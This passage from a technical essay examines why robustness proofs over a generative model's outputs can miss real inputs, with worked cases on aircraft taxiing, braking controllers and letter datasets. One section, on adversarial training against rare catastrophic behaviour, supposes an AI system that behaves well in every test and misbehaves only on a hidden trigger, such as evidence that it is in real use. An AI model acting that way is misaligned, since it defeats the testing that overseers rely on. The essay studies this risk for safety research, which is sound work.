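Three regions matter here. The covered part C holds the real inputs that are also in S, the missed region M holds the real inputs that are not, and I holds the invalid outputs, which are in S but not real. Then

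X = C ∪ M and S = C ∪ I

The robustness claim is about the largest loss on X, but the search measures the largest loss on S:

true worst case = max(worst loss on C, worst loss on M)

measured worst case = max(worst loss on C, worst loss on I)

The measured value can therefore be too low or too high, as some invented losses show:

| Worst loss on C | Worst loss on M | Worst loss on I | True worst case | Measured worst case |
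|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The measured value in the last row is right by accident. Filtering out the invalid outputs is sensible, but it lowers the value to 1.2, which is badly wrong.

### Why a missed region leaves no trace

A search for failures turns up invalid outputs in S because malformed images often confuse classifiers. A single latent code is enough to show that S contains such an output, and a person can look at the image and discard it. To show that S lacks a real input x, however, a tester must already have x from a source other than the generator and must show that every permitted code gives an image too far from x, neither of which a search for failures does.

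An invalid output from the generative model can make a proof fail, which leads someone to investigate, but a region the model misses lets the proof succeed, so the tester has no particular reason to look further.

A genuine failure, by contrast, shows that f is not robust without relying on the second or third premise. One realistic barred seven that f classifies as a 1 is enough, however poor the generator is in other respects. Searching a generator's outputs is therefore a good way to refute a claim of robustness, but it can support one only as far as S covers X.

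Formal verification avoids this problem elsewhere by deliberately making its approximations too large. Wu and colleagues replace the S-shaped curve of a sigmoid function, which is hard to reason about exactly, with a region between straight lines that contains the whole curve. If f is correct throughout the region, it is also correct on the curve. If not, the counterexample may be spurious, so their algorithm tightens the region around it and tries again. The approximation can cause false alarms but can't hide a failure. A search set would be just as safe if it contained all of X, however many invalid inputs it also contained, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it contains all of X.

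### How much a partial search proves

How often a model fails in use depends on how often it meets each kind of input. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call these frequencies the operational profile, and define the failure rate as the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. Let P be the operational profile. If f makes no errors on C, all its errors lie in M, so

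failure rate ≤ P(M) = 1 − P(C)

With exact coverage of 95%, f may still fail on 5% of real inputs, because the search can't rule out that f fails on all of M.

Tests on randomly chosen real inputs also bound the failure rate. If that rate is q, the chance that 1,000 such tests find no failures is (1 − q)^1,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. So if 1,000 held-out tests find no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. This fits the form that Bensalem and colleagues give for a statistical guarantee, P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, with ε = 0.003 and δ = 0.05.

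| Failure rate at most | Exact coverage needed, if f makes no errors on C | Clean random tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 99.7% | 998 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 29,956 |

A proof that f is correct on 95% of real inputs bounds the failure rate about as tightly as 59 tests with no failures, although the two methods are used to answer different questions.

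Random tests estimate how often f fails, as long as inputs keep arriving in the same proportions. Suppose barred sevens are 0.1% of all digits and f misreads every one. It still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, because the sample may contain no barred sevens. It would then misread every seven in an office where everyone bars them. A proof over C shows that f is right about every input in C, however rare and even if an attacker picks the inputs, but it doesn't cover inputs outside C.

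In practice, a tester has to estimate P(C) from a sample of real images, and could run f on those same images instead. If f fails only on uncovered images, the sample can't contain more failures than uncovered images, so testing f directly gives a bound at least as low. But estimating coverage doesn't require labels, and one estimate works for every model tested with the same generator.

### Are the missed inputs too rare to matter?

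Someone who trusts the method may reply that a good generator misses only rare inputs. If M makes up 0.1% of real inputs, the failure rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the search suggests, which would be acceptable for many products.

This is a reasonable defence if only the failure rate matters and someone has checked that P(M) is small. But it gives up the worst-case claim, which was the reason for searching instead of testing at random. A postal service that reads a million digits a day would also encounter 1,000 missed digits daily.

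The inputs a generator misses aren't always rare. Bau and colleagues studied a church generator that left out people, and rarity didn't explain the omission. The tested model has also often learned from the same data as the generator, so it may be weakest on the same unusual inputs that the generator misses. If the generator misses 1% of inputs, and the tested model errs on 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest, about two-thirds of all failures are among the missed inputs.

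Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an idea of how much loss under-produced inputs can cause. In their simulation, a generator predicts demand for several products, and software uses its samples to decide how much stock to order. Demand usually follows a regular pattern, but in rare situations it can shift. They designed the task to expose generators that match ordinary demand but under-represent rare, expensive outcomes. In the rare situations, orders based on the generator cost 4% more on average than orders based on the true distribution of demand, and in the worst 5% of cases, losses were 26% higher. The average understates the damage in the worst cases, as one would expect if the generator is wrong mainly about extremes.

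### Real inputs close to the search set

A better defence is that robustness carries over from S to nearby real inputs. A model that classifies a generated seven correctly will probably do the same for a real seven that differs from it by a few faint pixels.

One can make this precise. Take a real image x and the nearest output G(z), at projection distance d, and suppose that both have the same correct label. Define the margin at an image as the score that f gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other label. Suppose that a verifier has shown that the margin is at least m everywhere on S, and that moving an image by a distance t never changes the margin by more than Kt. This K is a Lipschitz constant of the model. The margin at x is then at least m − Kd, so f is right about x whenever

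K · d < m

The tester can safely choose any tolerance r below m/K, because an input within r of S can't be a failure. An imperfect optimiser may overestimate d, but this only makes the tester more cautious.

But the argument covers only real inputs near S. With a margin of 4 and a K of 10, they must be within 0.4 of it. Adding a bar that turns eight black pixels white moves an image of a seven by √8, or about 2.8. The argument would cover the new image at the same margin only if K were below about 1.4.

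A classifier can't have an arbitrarily small K, because it has to tell classes apart. Suppose f correctly classifies a generated seven and a generated one, each with a margin of at least m, and let D be the distance between them. The score for "seven" minus the score for "one" is at least m at the seven and at most −m at the one. If K also limits how fast this difference can change, K must be at least 2m/D, so m/K is at most D/2. The argument therefore can't cover inputs farther from S than half the distance between the generator's closest outputs of different classes.

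K is also hard to find. Sampling pairs of images and taking the largest change gives an underestimate, which would make the argument unsafe. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives a safe value, but usually one so large that the argument covers almost nothing. The distance d is unknown for any real input the tester hasn't collected. Conformal calibration can set a limit on d that, say, 95% of new inputs should satisfy, but the other 5% may exceed it.

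### Diffusion models and the thoroughness of the search

The third premise would hold if the generator could make everything, and diffusion models seem to come closest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and *3D-Learning* (2026) both use them to generate difficult training data, on the grounds that they can produce samples outside the range of the original data.

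A generative model can produce inputs outside the range of its training data and still miss other real inputs outside that range. For example, a model trained on dry runways might generate many scenes it never saw in training and still never generate rain.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) use diffusion models in the same way and account for the limited capacity of real generators. They call a generator Γ-expressive if, for every distribution of inputs that the tested model could face, some setting of the generator's weights produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance Γ of it. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A gap of this size can add as much as LΓ to the error in the worst case that the adversary finds, where L is the Lipschitz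 constant of the loss.

This is the margin argument applied to averages, and it has a weakness that the single-input version doesn't. If barred sevens are 1% of sevens and lie 2.8 from plain ones, a generator that makes perfect plain sevens and no barred ones is within about 0.028 of the real distribution. With L = 10, the error bound grows by only 0.28. But all of that error could fall on the barred sevens, each of which could have a loss 28 higher than its plain counterpart. Measuring Γ would also require a description of every distribution the model could face.

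Even if a diffusion model covers everything, the second premise is still a problem, because no search of an uncompressed diffusion model's enormous latent space is exhaustive. Katz and colleagues could verify their aircraft controller over every permitted latent code because their generator had only two latent numbers, but this also limited it to a narrow range of images. Switching to a diffusion model turns some unreachable inputs into rare or overlooked ones. This is an improvement, since a longer search can find them, but finding no failures still doesn't show that f is robust.

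Testers also rarely use the model's full range. They turn on guidance, use a compressed latent space or restrict the starting noise, and each of these settings can remove more real inputs from S.

### Can counterexamples expose a bad generator?

Wu and colleagues address the problem most directly. They verify a classifier over learned variations of one image, such as a photograph with different amounts of fog. The set of variations is

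S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

where the networks μ and σ give the centre and spread of the latent codes for image x. They concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that the method helps testers to find out when the generator is bad. If verification fails, it produces a counterexample. Someone can look at it and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, and a faulty generator may need more training data for that kind of input. If verification succeeds, the tester has a large class of inputs on which the classifier is known to be robust.

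The first half of this reply works well for invalid outputs and can sometimes help with valid outputs that the generator misses. If the counterexamples include many mangled barred sevens, the generator has probably learned barred sevens badly and may not produce proper ones.

But every counterexample is an element of S, so it can show that S contains something it shouldn't, but can at best hint at what S lacks. A generator that replaces people with plausible scenery, as the church generator did, produces no mangled people for anyone to notice. And when verification succeeds, there is no counterexample to inspect, so this check is unavailable just when the tester is about to rely on the result.

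The second half of the reply is correct. A successful proof does establish robustness over a large set of images, but it doesn't show how many real foggy photographs belong to that set.

### Training against the failures that a search finds

The same gap affects worst-case training. An input in M never appears in the training loss, so the training never adjusts the weights of f in response to it. The model may still get the input right by learning from ordinary data or generalising from C. It may also get worse on M as it improves on C, because it uses the same weights for both. For example, the MNIST model that Xiao and colleagues trained against latent search failed almost completely under pixel search.

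Training against a generator also makes later tests with that generator less informative. Suppose M is 5% of real inputs, f starts with a 2% error rate everywhere, and training removes every error on C and none on M. The real failure rate drops from 2% to 0.1%, but because the remaining failures are all in M, a search with this generator can't find any of them. A second generator would help only if it had different gaps.

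Distributionally robust optimisation extends worst-case training from single inputs to distributions. An adversary looks for the distribution q, within some set Q, on which the model has the highest average loss, and the model is trained to reduce that loss. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) used a generative language model as the adversary. They explicitly state an equivalent of the third premise, that the worst loss over Q is an upper bound on the loss in use if Q contains the distribution on which the model will be used. To keep the adversary realistic, they limit KL(q ‖ p), where p is the data distribution. This keeps q within the range of the data. Because the adversary's own text might be nonsense, they don't train on it, but use its probabilities to reweight the real training examples.

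In one test, the word "so" and a comma were added to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones, so that a classifier would learn to treat the addition as a sign of a negative review. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of reviews was 2% after ordinary training, 35% with the adversary, and 68% with a method that knew the groups in advance. The adversary achieved only about half of that method's gain, even though all the relevant reviews were in the training data.

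Newer methods let the adversary generate inputs outside the range of the data. Wen and Yang allow any diffusion model whose loss on the original data stays within a budget, which limits KL(p ‖ q) instead. They trained a forecasting model on two years of Californian electricity data and tested it on other years and regions. Its average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.026 for the method of Michel and colleagues and 0.045 for ordinary training. This is decent evidence that a wider set of distributions helps, although Wen and Yang ran the competing methods themselves. However, a limit on KL(p ‖ q) barely penalises an adversary that generates barred sevens at a hundredth of their real rate, and it doesn't ensure that the new inputs are ones the model will receive in use.

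The stock-ordering simulation shows the difference between reweighting a generator's samples and changing the generator. In the simulation's rare situations, orders based on the unmodified generator cost 22.63 more than the best possible ones. Reweighting its samples, which can't create outcomes that the generator didn't produce, raised this excess to 26.63. When Zhang and colleagues let the adversary use a modified generator, the excess fell to 9.01. Their guarantee limits how much the loss can change between the original generator and the modified one, but not how far the original generator is from reality.

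### A proof that assumes a faithful generator

Most of the work described so far does not emphasize the third premise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) include it in the statement of their theorem in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They asked how robust any classifier could possibly be on a given distribution of images, and assumed that a conditional generator, which takes a class label as well as a code, captures that distribution.

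Their proof works in the latent space, where codes follow a Gaussian. Take any imperfect classifier and consider the codes whose images it gets wrong, which have total probability α. Suppose that moving a code by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, and that an attacker may move an image by ε. The attacker can then cause an error from any code within ε/L of the error region. A theorem about Gaussians, the isoperimetric inequality, gives the smallest probability that this enlarged region can have:

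Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. If α is 5% and ε/L is 1, the result is about 26%. No classifier with a 5% error rate could then be right about more than 74% of images under attack.

For ten classes of BigGAN images and an ε of 2, the limit was 81.8%, while the paper's best classifier reached 49.1%. The classifiers were trained and attacked only on generated images. The assumption is true of those images by construction, because X is whatever the generator makes. But the paper concludes that the supposed inevitability of adversarial examples doesn't apply to real image distributions, which follows only if the generator is faithful.

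Even a small gap in the generator can keep the theorem's limit from applying. For handwritten digits, the limit applies to classifiers with an error rate of at least 1.5%. If the generator misses 1.5% of real digits, a classifier could make all its errors on those and none on generated digits. The theorem would then give no information about how vulnerable the classifier is beyond the errors it already makes.

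Another step in the paper depends on the same condition. To relate ordinary robustness to robustness on the generator's images, the proof constructs a hypothetical classifier that makes the same errors as f on those images and classifies everything else correctly. This is harmless if the generator's range includes every real image. Otherwise, the construction assumes correct answers on all the real images the generator misses.

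The assumption is explicit, so readers can compare it with other findings. A deeper version of BigGAN had by far the lowest recall of the generators in Deng and colleagues' table. The robustness study drew codes from a full Gaussian instead of BigGAN's usual truncated one, but it didn't measure how many real photographs the generator could reproduce.

### Training AI systems against rare catastrophic behaviour

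Some AI systems might behave well on almost every input and catastrophically on a few, and for these even one failure is too many. If such a system handles millions of requests, a failure rate below 0.3% could still mean thousands of failures. Two essays from 2019, Paul Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees* and Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discuss training the system against an adversary that looks for inputs that would cause catastrophic behaviour. The adversary has the same role as the generator in a worst-case search, so the training can remove only behaviour that the adversary can trigger.

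Some triggers may be impossible for any adversary to produce. Suppose a system misbehaves only if its input contains the prime factors of a particular very large number. The system can check the factors by multiplying them, but if nobody knows them, the adversary can't write the input. The system would pass every test, but could still misbehave later if someone factored the number and included the factors in an input. A more realistic trigger would be evidence that the system is in real use, which an adversary would have to fake convincingly.

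Christiano and Hubinger both consider making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a class of inputs instead of writing out a triggering input. An overseer then judges how the system would behave on an input of that kind. This lets the adversary describe "an input that contains the factors" without knowing what they are. But the overseer has to predict the system's behaviour without running it on such an input, and if the adversary never describes the right class, training leaves the failure in place.

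## What experiments with learned search sets have shown

Katz and colleagues documented the clearest case of a generator losing part of its data in the middle of a robustness study. They wanted to prove that a controller would keep a small aircraft, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, on the runway while it taxied at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes an image, and a neural network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. The steering angle is then

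φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

A conditional GAN stood in for the camera, generating images from p, θ and a latent code. It was trained on 10,000 simulated images in which the aircraft was up to 11 metres from the centreline (p) and up to 30 degrees off course (θ). Images with the same p and θ can still differ, for instance because the dashes of the centreline move in and out of view as the aircraft rolls forward, and the latent code had only two numbers to account for all such differences.

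### The generator that lost the dashes

The first GAN was convolutional, but most verification tools need a simpler kind of network. Katz and colleagues therefore used it to train two smaller generators, each with four hidden layers of 256 units. They trained one adversarially against the first GAN's discriminator. They trained the other with supervision to reproduce the image that the first GAN made for each latent code and aircraft position, with a small extra reward for fooling the discriminator.

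The supervised generator worked well, but the adversarial one appeared to produce only images of the runway between two dashes. This difference is consistent with their training objectives. Images of the runway between dashes are realistic, so a discriminator is unlikely to reject them, however often they appear. The supervised loss, however, penalized the generator whenever it omitted a dash that the first GAN had drawn.

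The original GAN's outputs closely matched the real images, including the dashes, so the loss happened when the researchers compressed it. A tester who had checked only the original and then verified with the smaller copy would have missed the loss.

The researchers noticed the collapse by placing real images next to each generator's closest outputs. They then measured it with the projection distance. For each training image, they fixed p and θ at that image's values and minimised the distance over the latent codes. Because there were only two latent numbers, they could use a verification method, which bounds the minimum distance over the whole latent range. A large distance therefore can't result from an optimiser getting stuck, as it can with gradient descent.

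The distances were smaller and more tightly grouped for the supervised generator than for the adversarial one. The image that the supervised generator reproduced worst came from near the limit of the permitted positions, and it differed from its nearest output by a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. For the adversarial generator, the nearest output to the worst image lacked large sections of the centreline dash. Someone could identify these missing sections by looking at that pair of images, but not from an overall score.

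### What the proof covered

Katz and colleagues used the supervised generator for the rest of their analysis. For each cell of their grid, they used the bounds on the steering command to work out which cells the aircraft could reach in the next time step. They repeated this until they knew which cells could ever lead off the runway.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, where it probably can't turn in time anyway. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

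This proof is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because it lets the latent code take any permitted value at each time step. It therefore also covers sequences in which a dash flickers in and out of view, which no real aircraft would see. But these extra sequences are made of the same images, so they don't extend the proof to images the generator can't produce.

The check on the generator is seriously limited because it measured distances to training images. It shows that the generator learned its training set, but we would need new images to know whether it also covers the rest of the same runway. With real simulator images, the controller stayed on the runway and moved towards the centre from nine starting positions, much as it did with generated images. These nine runs are some direct evidence that the controller typically behaves well, but they can't support a worst-case claim.

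Katz and colleagues didn't report a safety result for the collapsed generator, but such a result could have been very misleading. Suppose the network misjudged the aircraft's position by 3 metres whenever a dash was in view and was accurate otherwise. With a dash in view, the controller would steer towards a line 3 metres from the centre, because its estimate of p is zero there. A proof over images without dashes would place the aircraft at the centre. The aircraft passes dashes every time it taxies, so this failure would be common.

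The collapse might also have made no difference. If the network is least accurate on runway images without dashes, the collapsed generator would have kept the most difficult images, and the proof's result would have been about the same. Both generators and the controller existed, so running the proof a second time would have settled the question.

### Proving more about the same kind of generator

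Later work on this method has mostly tried to reduce the number of inconclusive cells. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) first explain how using a surrogate, a generator that replaces the camera, changes what can be proved. Nobody can write down the set of all images of a car 5 metres ahead, so they can't prove that a network reads every such image correctly. They instead prove that it correctly reads every image a particular GAN makes for that distance, a set that can be written down. They add that safety with the GAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

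Cai and colleagues traced the inconclusive results to two approximations in the earlier method. It computed the range of possible steering commands in a cell without tracking which command went with which position. It also rounded the result up to whole grid cells after every step, and the excess accumulated. Cai and colleagues kept the link between position and command, and joined several time steps into one large network so they rounded less often. For the taxiing aircraft, this reduced the computed region where it could end up from 661 cells to 240.

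They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance to the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. In the simpler version, a GAN turns the distance and four latent numbers into a greyscale image, and 20 times a second the controller chooses how hard to brake.

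Here, when the method took one step at a time, rounding kept it from proving any cell safe. A slow car moves much less than one cell in a twentieth of a second, but rounding up means that it might have reached the next cell. After enough steps, the method can't rule out a collision even for a car that is almost stationary 60 metres from the obstacle. Joining three steps together let the method prove 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

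*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) decided all of them, using the same GAN. Its procedure first looks for failures by sampling thousands of starting states and latent codes in each cell. If it finds none, it tries several kinds of proof in turn. The most productive kind starts from a collision and works backwards to find the states that could lead to one. It accounted for 3,774 of the cells proved safe.

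| Study of the grey braking problem | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |

Of the 3,868 undecided cells, all but one turned out to be safe. This substantial advance makes the search over this GAN's outputs as thorough as one could want, apart from possible floating-point errors in the software, which Akinwande and colleagues don't rule out. But raising the number of cells proved safe from 2,669 to 6,536 doesn't extend the search to images the GAN can't generate.

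### Most of the unsafe cells have little to do with images

The 3,464 unsafe cells might seem to show that the GAN produces plenty of challenging images. They mostly reflect the physics of braking. In this benchmark, a car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and by a further 5.40 at full force, or 7.93 in total. From a speed of v it therefore needs at least

v² / (2 × 7.93) metres

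to stop, which is about 57 metres at the top speed of 30 metres per second. Adding this up over all speeds, about 31.5% of the grid is too close to the obstacle for any controller to avoid a collision. That is about 3,150 cells' worth, and cells that lie partly in this area also count as unsafe.

So at most a few hundred cells are unsafe because of what the controller saw or did. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a colour version of the problem with a different generator and perception network, and found 3,498 unsafe cells, almost the same number. This agreement doesn't show that both generators cover the real images well, because even two generators that produced only blank images would each give at least as many unsafe cells as the physics makes unavoidable.

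Only the claim about the 6,536 safe cells depends on coverage. In each cell the car has room to stop, and the proof shows that it does stop if it sees only images from this GAN. A real image that the GAN can't make might lead the network to overestimate the distance and brake too late.

### What a similarity of 0.449 says about the GAN

Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the GAN's images match the camera's. They took 2,487 frames from a driving simulator, had the GAN generate an image for the distance recorded with each frame, and compared that image with the frame. The average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.449. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues say the GAN gets the scene's average brightness right but loses its structure.

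The score doesn't establish that the proof covers images that look nothing like the real ones, although this may be true. According to an appendix, the GAN's latent numbers were set to the centre of their range for every frame. The score is therefore based on one output for each distance, whereas the proof covers every output in the range. Another latent code might give a much better match.

The measurement still gives an upper limit on the projection distance. The centre of the range is a permitted code, so the nearest output can't be farther from a frame than the central one. For the car, the root-mean-square error was 0.1862 per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Over a 32 × 32 pixel image, this puts the typical projection distance at about 6 at most, a limit too loose to be much use. The same calculation for the small runway generator gives at most 0.46, less than the effect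 of turning one white pixel black. This is useful evidence of a close match, although that generator was derived from a GAN whose training data included the test frames.

A much closer match for the car is doubtful because the permitted range of latent codes is so narrow. Cai and colleagues restrict each of the four latent numbers to between −0.01 and 0.01, so the farthest permitted code is only 0.02 from the centre. Getting halfway from the central output to a frame at distance 6 would require the image to change by 3 while the code changes by at most 0.02, a rate of at least 150 per unit. A generator might do this if its training codes came from an equally narrow range. If they came from a range of −1 to 1, the permitted box would cover one hundred-millionth of the latent space, and most of what the GAN learned would probably lie outside the search set.

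Another reason for caution about the score is that the GAN's training data isn't public, so Akinwande and colleagues couldn't confirm that it hadn't been trained on these frames. It may also have been trained on a different road or with different simulator settings, in which case it would score badly on these frames even if it had learned its own data perfectly. The low score would still matter to anyone who wanted to use the proof for the road in these frames, but it would indicate a data mismatch rather than mode collapse.

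For comparison, they trained their own generator for the grey images. It had about a fourteenth as many parameters and scored 0.713 by the same rule. For colour images, their generator scored 0.823 and the older GAN scored 0.489. The colour comparison is less even because the new generator received the true value of its one latent number, the height of the sun, for each frame, while the GAN received the centre of its range.

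With the colour generator, the procedure decided just over 80% of the cells and proved 4,677 safe. To make this feasible, the researchers replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. In a smaller test, the convolutional network had an average distance error of 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 for the original, but the procedure proved 120 cells for the convolutional network and only 10 for the original in the same computing time. The need for a proof can therefore affect the choice of tested model as well as the generator, and a buyer who wants the more accurate network would get one with fewer proved cells.

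Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". All their frames also came from a simulator, so even a generator that reproduced every frame would not show how well the simulator matches a camera on a real road.

### Letters for which the true set is known

Nobody has a full list of the photographs that a generator should make, but there is such a list for FONTS, a dataset of letters with a known manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) describe its construction in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. For each letter in each of the 1,000 fonts, they chose 112 random combinations of shift, shear, size and rotation, with rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. This gives 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each step from the transformation values to the pixels is differentiable,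 so a gradient search can run over the true set just as it can over a generator's outputs.

They also trained a VAE-GAN for each letter, as though the true set were unknown. FONTS therefore has both an exact and a learned search set for the same letters, which makes it well suited to studying what the learned set omits.

Failures found with the learned generators mostly looked like those found in the true set. They were letters that had been rotated, slanted or moved, which are the variations that went into the data, while ordinary pixel attacks produced what looked like random noise. This is encouraging, though limited, evidence that the generators had learned the right kinds of variation.

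Stutz and colleagues then measured how far each failure was from real images, using its distance to the flat surface spanned by the 50 nearest ones. By this measure, failures from a good VAE-GAN were hardly distinguishable from ordinary test images. They attribute the differences that did appear to how well the VAE-GAN approximates the data.

But the measurement starts from generated images, so it can't detect what the generator leaves out. Each real letter in FONTS comes with its font and angle, so a tester could use projection distances from real letters to report specific gaps, such as 40 particular fonts or all rotations beyond 80 degrees, instead of a score.

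Stutz and colleagues found that classifiers with fewer errors on ordinary test images also failed less often under search with a learned generator. This held for several attacks and several kinds of network, which is good evidence that such a search measures something real. But test error is an average, so the pattern could hold even if the generator missed a few fonts entirely and every classifier misread them.

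A further experiment shows how much the choice of generator can matter. It used the same data and classifier but replaced the separate generators with a single VAE-GAN for all classes, and allowed each latent number to change by no more than 0.1. Some changes still turned one character into another, such as a 4 into a 9. Training a classifier on failures from the separate generators had improved its accuracy on new images, but training on failures from the single generator made accuracy slightly worse than ordinary training did, both on FONTS and on handwritten characters. The harm came from invalid outputs, though, so the experiment doesn't show what omissions would do.

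### How closely a learned set can reproduce real alterations

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* comes closer to measuring omissions. Its generator learns to alter real images by training on pairs of an image x and a real altered version x̃. The search set for x contains every output the generator can produce from x using a latent code of length at most ε.

The necessary subset property holds for a pair, with approximation error δ, if the set contains an image within δ of x̃. This error is the projection distance for a set that belongs to a single image. A mathematically defined set of pixel changes has zero error for every alteration that fits the definition. A learned set has no such guarantee, and the paper's first theorem is meant to provide one.

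The encoder assigns x̃ a Gaussian distribution of codes. Suppose the images made from these codes have an average squared error of E. Any region that contains 95% of the distribution must include at least one code with an error of E/0.95 or less, because if every code in the region had a larger error, those codes alone would put the average above E. So if the average error is small, a nearby code reproduces x̃ well.

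The search set, however, is centred on the codes that the model expects before it has seen x̃, and these may be different. The theorem therefore needs a larger radius:

ε = Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

Here r is the radius within which the chosen share of a standard Gaussian lies, Kᵢ limits how far the two distributions differ in coordinate i, and B is a constant that depends on these limits. If training were perfect, every Kᵢ would be zero, ε would shrink to r, and the error would shrink to zero. According to a footnote, real VAEs may never reach this point.

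In the paper's CIFAR-10 measurements, the average KL divergence between the two distributions is 69.3. The sum of the Kᵢ must be at least twice the divergence, so √(ΣKᵢ) is at least 11.8 for a typical image, even before adding Br. The largest radius in the robustness tests was 10.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sets used in those tests contain a typical real alteration. The theorem explains why training a VAE should tend to produce good coverage, but measurements are needed to show that it did.

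These are the measured errors, averaged over the test set:

| Alterations | Best match in the learned set | Random image from the learned set | Encoder's own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, rotated, shifted and skewed | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of corruption | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Photographs of scenes under different lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

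MNIST has by far the largest error, even though rotation, shift and skew are the simplest alterations here and the only ones with an exact definition. The digits don't necessarily have the worst coverage, because a white stroke on a black background produces large pixel errors if it is slightly out of place, while a photograph with a little too much fog is only slightly wrong everywhere. One therefore can't compare the errors between datasets or apply a single tolerance to all of them.

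In each row, the best match in the set is worse than the encoder's reconstruction by a factor of 1.5 to 5. The encoder can use any code, whereas the set contains only codes within the radius. The radius limit therefore probably excludes some of the codes that would best reproduce real alterations, though an imperfect search for the best match could also produce this gap.

The averages can hide a corruption that the learned set reproduces poorly. If the set reproduced eleven of the twelve corruptions with an error of 0.001 and the twelfth with an error of 0.049, the average would still be 0.005. Separate figures for each corruption would reveal the larger error.

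### Results that depend on the size of the search set

The same study is a rare test of how a model's measured robustness changes when only the search set changes. It tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the latent encodings, respectively. Each larger set contains the smaller ones. In the table, the first two columns of figures show ordinary accuracy on real corrupted images, and the last three show accuracy under worst-case search.

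| Classifier trained on | The 12 corruptions | Three other corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted images | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the learned set | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

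The best classifier's worst-case accuracy is 72.1% when the search covers only the smallest set and 55.6% when it covers the largest. Searching only the smallest set also hides most of the advantage of training on worst cases rather than random images, which is 3.5 percentage points with that set and 12.2 with the largest.

This is evidence that omissions from the search set can considerably change a robustness result, but it doesn't cleanly measure hidden real failures. Some codes beyond the smallest radius produce images similar to ones inside it, and the larger sets may contain alterations that never occur in reality. Widening the radius also adds some of every kind of image that lies farther out, whereas mode dropping removes a particular kind.

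The column for the three other corruptions is closer to that situation, because the study left one kind of blur, one weather effect and one digital effect out of the generator's training. A classifier trained on worst cases from the learned set still got 89.9% of these images right, almost the same as for the twelve corruptions the generator had learned. This is some evidence that robustness carries over to inputs outside the search set. But the generator had learned several other corruptions from each of the same categories, so these were fairly easy cases. The study also measured only ordinary accuracy on them, and the classifier might do much worse on their most difficult examples.

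The results for lighting are less favourable. The task was to label the materials in a scene, and the data covered about a thousand scenes under 25 kinds of lighting. On real photographs with changed lighting, the model trained on such photographs had an accuracy of 45.2%, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on random images from the learned set and 41.7% for the one trained on worst cases from that set. Under worst-case search of the learned set at the largest radius, the model trained on worst cases did better, with 35.4% against 27.1% for the model trained on real photographs.

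This can happen because average and worst-case performance are different. But the random images from the learned set were meant to look like real changes in lighting, and they were a poorer substitute for the photographs than an average error of only 0.006 would suggest. The learned set probably lacks something that the real photographs contain, or adds something that they don't. Either way, a tester who relied on the learned set would choose the model that does worse on the photographs.

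### The experiment that would measure the damage

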